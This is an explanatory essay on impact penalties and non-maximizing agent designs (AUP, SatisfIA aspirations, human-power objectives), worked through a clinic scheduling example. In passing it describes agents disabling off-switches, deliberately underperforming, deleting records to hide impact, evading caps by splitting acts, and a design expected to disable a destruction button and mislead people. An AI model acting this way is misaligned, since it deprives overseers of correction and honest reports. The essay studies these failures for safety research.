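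The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem but can lead to *offsetting*, where agents undo their own good work. In another gridworld, a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent rescues it. The agent gets its reward as soon as it takes the vase off the belt, but the penalty continues while the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken without the agent. An agent with a discounted relative reachability penalty put the vase back on the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Arbital describes a more serious case, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. The clinic's agent might send reminders, record the better attendance and then cancel other appointments until the waiting room was as empty as before.

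The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the next baseline includes it, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline performed well in both the sushi and vase environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline for similar reasons.

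A single-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. The usual solution is to simulate both possibilities further into the future, with the agent doing nothing after the first step.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for measuring impact. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Arbital describes another problem, in which two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can reason that its own work changes almost nothing, although together they may change a great deal.

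### How well the penalties worked

Krakovna and colleagues also used a gridworld in which the shortest path to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner. Agents with no penalty and agents with the simpler reachability measure took that path and scored 0. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took a longer path and scored close to 1. However, the researchers chose the weight for each penalty that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which someone deploying an agent wouldn't have.

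Turner and colleagues tested several agents in five gridworlds, each with one thing the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue, or interfering with a pallet on its way to someone else.

| Agent | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 | off-switch, rescue |
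| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 | rescue |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | 4 | off-switch |
| AUP learned by trial and error | 4 | off-switch |
| Full AUP | 5 | none |

Full AUP used the stepwise baseline and penalized both gains and losses. It had a perfect model of each gridworld and could look nine steps ahead. The agent that learned by trial and error had no such model and disabled its off-switch because it missed the delayed effect.

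The auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate test as few as five were enough. This suggests designers may not need to know which abilities matter, at least in a gridworld of a few dozen squares. An office or a region has far more possible states, and Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds.

Developers of language-model agents mostly use simpler methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that give each command only the access it needs or block commands that are hard to reverse. These guards limit specific kinds of side effect, so they work more like constraints than like a preference for low total impact.

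### A penalty for the clinic's agent

The clinic's table already gives footprints, so the agent can choose the act with the highest value minus λ times footprint. With threats excluded and no threshold, S overtakes T when λ exceeds about 0.29, R overtakes S when λ exceeds 5, and N overtakes R when λ exceeds 30.

| λ | Act chosen |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.29 | T |
| From 0.29 to 5 | S |
| From 5 to 30 | R |
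| Above 30 | N |

The director would probably be satisfied with any λ between 0.29 and 30, a roughly hundredfold range. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing and reducing it until the AI does something useful. At the clinic, the agent would then choose R first. But if the only options were N and T, the agent would switch from doing nothing to running the region as λ fell past 1.11. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a real AI might have no safe setting in between.

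*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a related penalty for language-model agents and adjusts λ during use, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones.

The penalty can't replace the constraint against threats, because threatening the clinic's own patients is wrong even though it changes less of the world than taking over a region. If L were allowed, it would outscore both S and T for any λ between 0.25 and 0.4. At 0.3, L scores 76, S 73.5 and T 73.

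The agent could instead apply the threshold and the constraint first, then choose the act with the smallest footprint from {R, S, T}. This needs no λ and selects R. It can never select N, because N isn't permitted. But the agent then minimizes footprint as a secondary objective, so it would choose R over S to save three points of footprint, even if S were worth 1,000.

### Too much minimizing

An agent that minimizes its impact is still optimizing as hard as it can. GreaterWrong warns that trying to reduce impact to zero may have its own bad results, because an agent that seeks even the tiniest reductions would tend to exploit any flaw in how impact is measured.

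One result is that the agent does its task as badly as the rule allows. Suppose the value and footprint of reminders are both proportional to the share of patients who get them. Reminding five patients in six would have a value of 50, which just meets the threshold, and would reduce the footprint from 2 to about 1.7, so an agent that minimized footprint would leave out one patient in six. An agent with a penalty and any λ below 30 would remind everyone, because each reminder would add more value than the penalty took away.

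Preventing change can also require drastic action. Arbital describes an AI that controls the weather so that its later acts won't disturb the weather, and one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been without the AI. Another alters its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. The clinic's agent might ask patients not to tell anyone about the reminders, since word could spread to other clinics.

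Secrecy is a particular danger if the measure is based on detection. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals treats an AI's impact as low if an observer would need a lot of information about the future to tell whether the AI had been turned on. An agent could improve its score by doing less, but also by deleting records that the director needs to find out what went wrong.

The alternative proposed on GreaterWrong is to get the impact fairly low and then stop reducing it. The agent might treat any footprint up to 5 as good enough and not distinguish between 2 and 1.7. It would then have no reason to leave patients out or keep them quiet, but it would still need some way to choose between R and S.

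### A preference or a cap

A hard cap puts this idea into practice by forbidding any act whose footprint is above a fixed limit. With a cap of 10, the permission set shrinks to {R, S}, and an agent that maximizes value does S. The cap's main advantage is that it allows no exceptions, however valuable the act. If the agent mistakenly estimated T's value at 1,000, a penalty with λ = 1 would give T a score of 910 and S a score of 70, but a cap of 10 would still rule T out.

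Neither method works if the agent gets the footprint wrong. If it estimated T's footprint at 5 instead of 90, T would fall within the cap and rank above S at every λ.

Caps also have weaknesses that penalties don't. Like the limit of three messages per patient, a cap gives the agent no reason to stay below it, so the agent might raise its footprint from 5 to 10 for a tenth of a point of value. An agent can also get around a cap on each act by dividing a large act into small ones. If it could get from S to T by signing 17 equal agreements, each adding 5 points of footprint and about 1.5 points of value, a cap of 5 per act would allow all of them, while a penalty with any λ above 0.29 would rule out each one. A cap on the running total would prevent this, but someone would have to decide when to reset the total.

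Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because a fixed limit is too inflexible to be a general rule. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs, so it can't make an omelette, no matter how much someone wants one. A cap can also conflict with the threshold. If the director set the cap at 1, no act worth 50 would meet it, and the permission set would be empty.

The clinic would do better with both methods. A cap of 10 would rule out T even if the agent overestimated T's value, and a small λ, such as 0.5, would discourage needless side effects below the cap while still favouring S over R.

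The cap could also be the point at which the agent has to ask for approval. Arbital suggests that even an imperfect impact measure could help an AI decide which parts of a plan to show its operators, starting with the largest effects. The director could then approve a necessary exception, though the agent would get less done on its own. In a smaller test of three models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

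## Agents that aim for a range and then apply safety criteria

An agent that doesn't have to maximize anything can usually do its task in many ways. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024, corrected February 2025) give the agent a target loose enough to leave many plans open, then have it use safety criteria to choose among them. The paper comes from SatisfIA, a project on non-maximizing agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

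The agent tracks one or more *evaluation metrics*, such as the number of apples in a kitchen, more of which isn't always better. Its *aspiration* is a range for the expected total at the end of the task. SatisfIA's example is an AI whose task would be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

### Hitting the target on average

With a single metric, the agent works as follows.

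1. For each state and each act, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach. These are the ends of the *feasible interval*.
2. It chooses a candidate act freely from all its options.
3. It moves its target range just far enough to fit the candidate's feasible interval, and shrinks the range if necessary.
4. If the candidate would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent adds a *counteracting act* that errs in the other direction. It gives the candidate the highest probability that keeps the overall expectation in range.
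5. It draws one of the two acts, does it, and passes an updated target on to the next state.

Heitzig's team illustrates these steps with a shopping trip on which an agent should get 2.5 apples on average. The agent can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Walking therefore yields 3 to 6 apples, taking the bus yields 2 to 4 on average, and staying at home yields none.

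If the candidate is walking, even the lowest total, three apples, is above the target of 2.5, so the agent adds staying at home as a second option. It walks and buys three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, for an average of 2.5. If the candidate is the bus, the agent needs no second act because the target is already between the lowest and highest averages, 2 and 4. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so an agent that reaches the market aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys three apples 75% of the time and six otherwise. The bus gets the agent to the market with probability 2/3, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75, or 2.5.

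A simpler rule would lower the agent's target by what it has already gained. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), a report on earlier experiments that Heitzig supervised, shows how this can fail. An agent aims for 10, but half the time its first step brings 15, and it can't give any back. Otherwise it reaches exactly 10, so it averages 12.5. To average 10, it would have to aim for 5 whenever it didn't get the 15.

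An agent that targets an average may therefore have to do poor work deliberately. If the clinic's agent got a value of 90 by luck in half of all cases, it could average 75 only by aiming for 60 in the rest. Some patients would then get worse service because others had been lucky.

The design guarantees that the expected total falls within the range if the agent's model gives the right probability for every result of every act and the starting target is feasible. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The probabilities in step 4 keep the average in range at each choice. Passing the target on to the next state also preserves the average, because if the agent aims a quarter of the way up the feasible interval in every possible next state, it averages a quarter of the way up the interval of the act that led there. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the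 agent always knows which one it is in, and that it never returns to an earlier one.

Real agents can't count on a correct model or a feasible target. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a different type of agent, one that aims for at least a certain level, with no upper limit. When no option could reach that level, the agent kept exploring and never settled on one. In simulations, it lost less if it adjusted the level based on the evidence.

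### What a ceiling changes

Suppose the clinic's director replaces the threshold of 50 with a target range of 70 to 80 in expected value, and keeps the constraint against threats. S meets the target with 75. Doing T for certain gives 100, which is above the range, although a satisficing rule with a minimum of 70 would have permitted it.

Dima and colleagues treat satisficing as the special case in which the target range extends up to the highest feasible total. Even then, the top of the range may later fall below the highest feasible total, because a state sometimes has a wider feasible interval than the act that led to it, while the target range never widens.

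SatisfIA rejects satisficing because a satisficer still treats a higher score as better, even if it stops before the maximum. The project cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. But aiming for a range also makes the measure a target. If the clinic's agent could edit the attendance records, it could make them show 75 as easily as 100. A ceiling helps most when the measure is reliable except at extreme values.

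An upper limit is odd as a moral rule, but less odd for a metric that doesn't represent goodness. A director who asks for 30 to 40 fewer missed appointments a month is describing the size of the job, and an agent that prevents 3,000 has probably done a different job from the one the director requested.

### Different acts with the same average

The ceiling limits only expected value, so the agent can still do T some of the time. If it does T with probability 0.75 and nothing (N) with probability 0.25, its expected value is 75, the same as for S. Its expected footprint is 67.5, compared with 5 for S. With a range of 70 to 80, it may do T with a probability of up to 0.8.

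In a more alarming example from Heitzig's team, an agent told to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. With the right probabilities, it would hit the target on average.

The agent's free choice of candidate can also have unexpected results. These are some of the possibilities at the clinic with a target of 70 to 80.

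| Free candidate | Counteracting act | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| S | none needed | S every time |
| R | S | R 33%, S 67% |
| R | T | R 75%, T 25% |
| N | S | N 7%, S 93% |
| N | T | N 30%, T 70% |

In the table, the chance of T is largest after the smallest candidate, N, because the agent then needs a lot of value to make up for doing nothing, and T supplies the most. A safety criterion that applied only to the free candidate could therefore make T more likely by favouring small acts.

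One remedy is to add metrics. Dima and colleagues allow any number of them, and their target is a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An agent's task could be to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The clinic's director could require an expected value of at least 70 and an expected footprint of at most 10. The agent could still choose T up to 7.5% of the time, because the smaller footprints of R and S would offset T's.

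A metric can also record whether an event happens, scoring 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected total is then the probability of the event. The director could cap the probability that one agent ends up controlling the region's bookings at 0.001, which would limit T directly. But she can do this only for events she thinks of in advance.

### Criteria for the remaining freedom

Dima and colleagues propose general criteria that the agent can apply when it picks its candidates, to guard against dangers that nobody has listed. One is low variance, which means the total should rarely be far from its average. S always gives 75, so its variance is zero. The mix of T and N gives either 100 or 0 and has a variance of 1,875. This criterion rules out such gambles, but not extreme acts with predictable results. For example, taking over just enough clinics to produce a value of exactly 75 would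 also have zero variance.

Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, such as a record of what people do in the same job. Dima and colleagues measure it by KL divergence, as developers do with language models. If the default is the clinic's base distribution with the threats removed, always doing S has a divergence of about 2.5 bits and the mix of T and N has 7.2. The mix has a higher divergence because managers almost never do T.

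The most unusual criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. The aim is to keep the agent out of positions from which it could cause chaos, whether through a fault or on purpose. The measure is the largest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that the agent could give to the sequence of future states. It is zero at the end of the task, and for earlier states the agent computes it backwards:

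D(s) = log Σ exp(D(s, a)), summing over all acts a,

D(s, a) = the average over next states s′ of [D(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a)].

In a world without chance, where different acts always lead to different states, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of possible courses of events. Suppose that for ten days the agent can make one yes-or-no decision per day for each clinic it runs. After S, it runs one clinic and has 2¹⁰ possible courses, or 10 bits. After T, it runs eleven clinics and has 2¹¹⁰, or 110 bits. Disordering potential therefore counts against T even if the agent intends to run the ten additional clinics well.

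The measure doesn't distinguish harmful disorder from harmless disorder. If the agent also controlled a waiting-room screen with a million dots, each on or off, every new picture would add a million bits. With a model that tracked the dots, controlling the screen would look far more dangerous than controlling the region. A designer would need some idea of what matters to decide which features the model should include.

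### Fourteen apples in seven days

A criterion that sounds sensible can produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In another example from Heitzig's team, an agent has seven days to end up with 14 apples. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Harvesting two a day would be enough, so one might expect a criterion against extremes to favour something like that.

One such criterion keeps the target near the middle of the range of totals the agent can still reach. If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, the other six days can change the total by anything from −36 to +36, so the middle of the range is *a*. The target of 14 is closest to the middle when *a* is 6, the largest possible harvest. The agent harvests 6 apples on the first day, 6 on the second and 2 on the third, and then lies in the grass.

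A related criterion keeps each day's change in the number of apples near zero. The agent now harvests nothing for four days, the longest it can wait and still collect 14 apples. It then has to harvest 2, 6 and 6 over the next three days.

Summing the two squared distances doesn't solve the problem, as the third row shows. The last column is the sum of the squared daily harvests, so it is lower when the work is spread more evenly.

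| What the agent minimizes | Harvest, day by day | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of what is reachable | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Size of the day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Both squared distances added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 1 more | 58 |
| Sum of squares over the whole week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

The first three rules fail because they cover only the next step. Harvesting nothing today scores well on the size of the day's change, but that measure leaves out the large harvests this will require at the weekend. A farsighted rule includes them. If the agent spreads the remaining apples evenly over the six days after the first, the week's sum of squares is a² + (14 − a)²/6, where a is the first harvest. This is 32.7 for a first harvest of 0, 28 for 2 and 46.7 for 6, so the agent harvests 2.

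Disordering potential is farsighted in this sense, and Dima and colleagues also give a farsighted formula for variance. Farsighted criteria take more computation. To calculate the variance of its total, the agent has to predict how it will choose at every later step.

### Drawing instead of minimizing

Dima and colleagues advise against simply choosing the act that does best on the safety criteria. Any list of criteria probably leaves something out, and an agent that strictly minimized the combined score would be optimizing a flawed objective again. They suggest adding the criteria into a single loss and drawing acts by *softmin*:

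probability of a ∝ exp(−β × loss(a)).

With β at zero, every act is equally likely. As β grows, the act with the lowest loss becomes almost certain.

Suppose the clinic's agent still has a target of 70 to 80, uses footprint as its loss, and sets β so that it is 100 times as likely to draw N as T when both are available. It draws its free candidate and its counteracting act separately in this way. The table compares its overall chance of doing T with that of an agent that always takes the available act with the smallest footprint.

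| | Strict minimization | Softmin |
|---|---|---|
| All footprints correct | 0% | 0.6% |
| T's footprint wrongly recorded as 1 | 70% | 28% |

Softmin hurts slightly when the criterion is right and helps considerably when it is wrong. But the second row assumes that β stays the same. Heitzig's team also suggests setting β automatically from the gap between the largest and smallest losses. If the agent did this with the wrong footprints, the gap would shrink from 90 to 5, β would rise, and T's chance would be 65%, which would remove most of the protection.

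Dima and colleagues compare random drawing to quantilization. Here too, it helps only if harmful acts are rare among the adequate ones.

The team also considers using criteria as filters. The agent would first discard every act whose loss is more than a tenth of the way from the lowest to the highest, then apply softmin to the remaining acts with another criterion. With correct footprints, this would remove anything above 9 at the clinic, including T. Unlike adding the scores, filtering prevents a good score on one criterion from making up for a terrible score on another.

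The target range and safety criteria don't stop the agent from delegating to another system. The agent couldn't always rely on a helper that maximized value, because the result would overshoot the range, but a helper that produced a value of 75 by drastic means would meet the target. Heitzig's team considers a rule against causing other agents to maximize, but leaves it outside the project for now.

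### What the experiments cover

The guarantee has been proved mathematically, and the main experiment in the 2024 paper measures how quickly suitable reference plans can be found. With d metrics, the agent needs d + 1 reference plans whose expected totals surround the target. Dima and colleagues searched for such plans in randomly generated environments and found that the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d. They conjecture that this holds more widely. The paper reports no experiment on whether low variance, low disordering potential or closeness to a default makes an agent safer.

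The 2023 experiments tested whether agents could learn to hit a target without starting with a correct model. The results were promising in *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. They fell short in more complex settings, including a small boat-racing game and an empty room that the agent had to cross.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* traces much of the difficulty to inaccurate estimates. A maximizer can underestimate the reward of every act and still choose the best one if it ranks that act first, but an agent that passes a target from one step to the next needs accurate estimates of the amounts. Early in training, the agents underestimated what they could gain, so they took the highest-reward acts and overshot. Later, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each run to bring the total back down. After a million training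 steps, one version of the agents that rescaled their targets caught up with the agents that used simple subtraction, but it still did poorly in the empty room.

Heitzig's team had planned further posts on farsighted criteria and test environments for its series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. In January 2026, the series index listed five posts, which did not include the planned ones.

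### A later design based on human power

Heitzig has since worked on an agent that tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. Unlike the agents that aim for a range, this agent has an objective to increase, but it still selects acts by a soft random draw. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presented the first version, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised one from explicit axioms.

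The agent doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. For each goal g that a person might have, it estimates the chance C(g) that she could reach it, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

so someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes counts for 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that cover four outcomes counts for none.

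In its simplest setting, the measure combines people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summing over people.

This gives the most weight to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing her last choice between two options.

In the clinic example, suppose the managers of ten other clinics can each choose among four booking arrangements, and T would permanently leave each manager with only one. P would fall from about −1.3 to −3.3. The agent chooses each act with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after the act. If Q also fell by 2 bits and β were 5, T would be about a thousand times less likely than an act that left everyone's power unchanged.

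Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an agent that fully maximized the measure might push those aspects to undesirable extremes. They expect the agent to show some desirable behaviors, such as asking for confirmation. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the agent asks her to confirm once before it obeys.

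They also expect the agent to behave in some troubling ways. It would probably let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

The only experiment so far, in the 2025 paper, is small. A robot shared a gridworld with one simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The 2026 paper contains only theory and leaves larger tests to a follow-up. Heitzig and Potham ask independent researchers to try to make the whole approach fail.

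They mention that a designer could instead use human power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall below its starting level. This constraint would forbid T at the clinic if T reduced the other managers' power. But R and S might both remain permitted, and the agent would then still need a way to choose between them.
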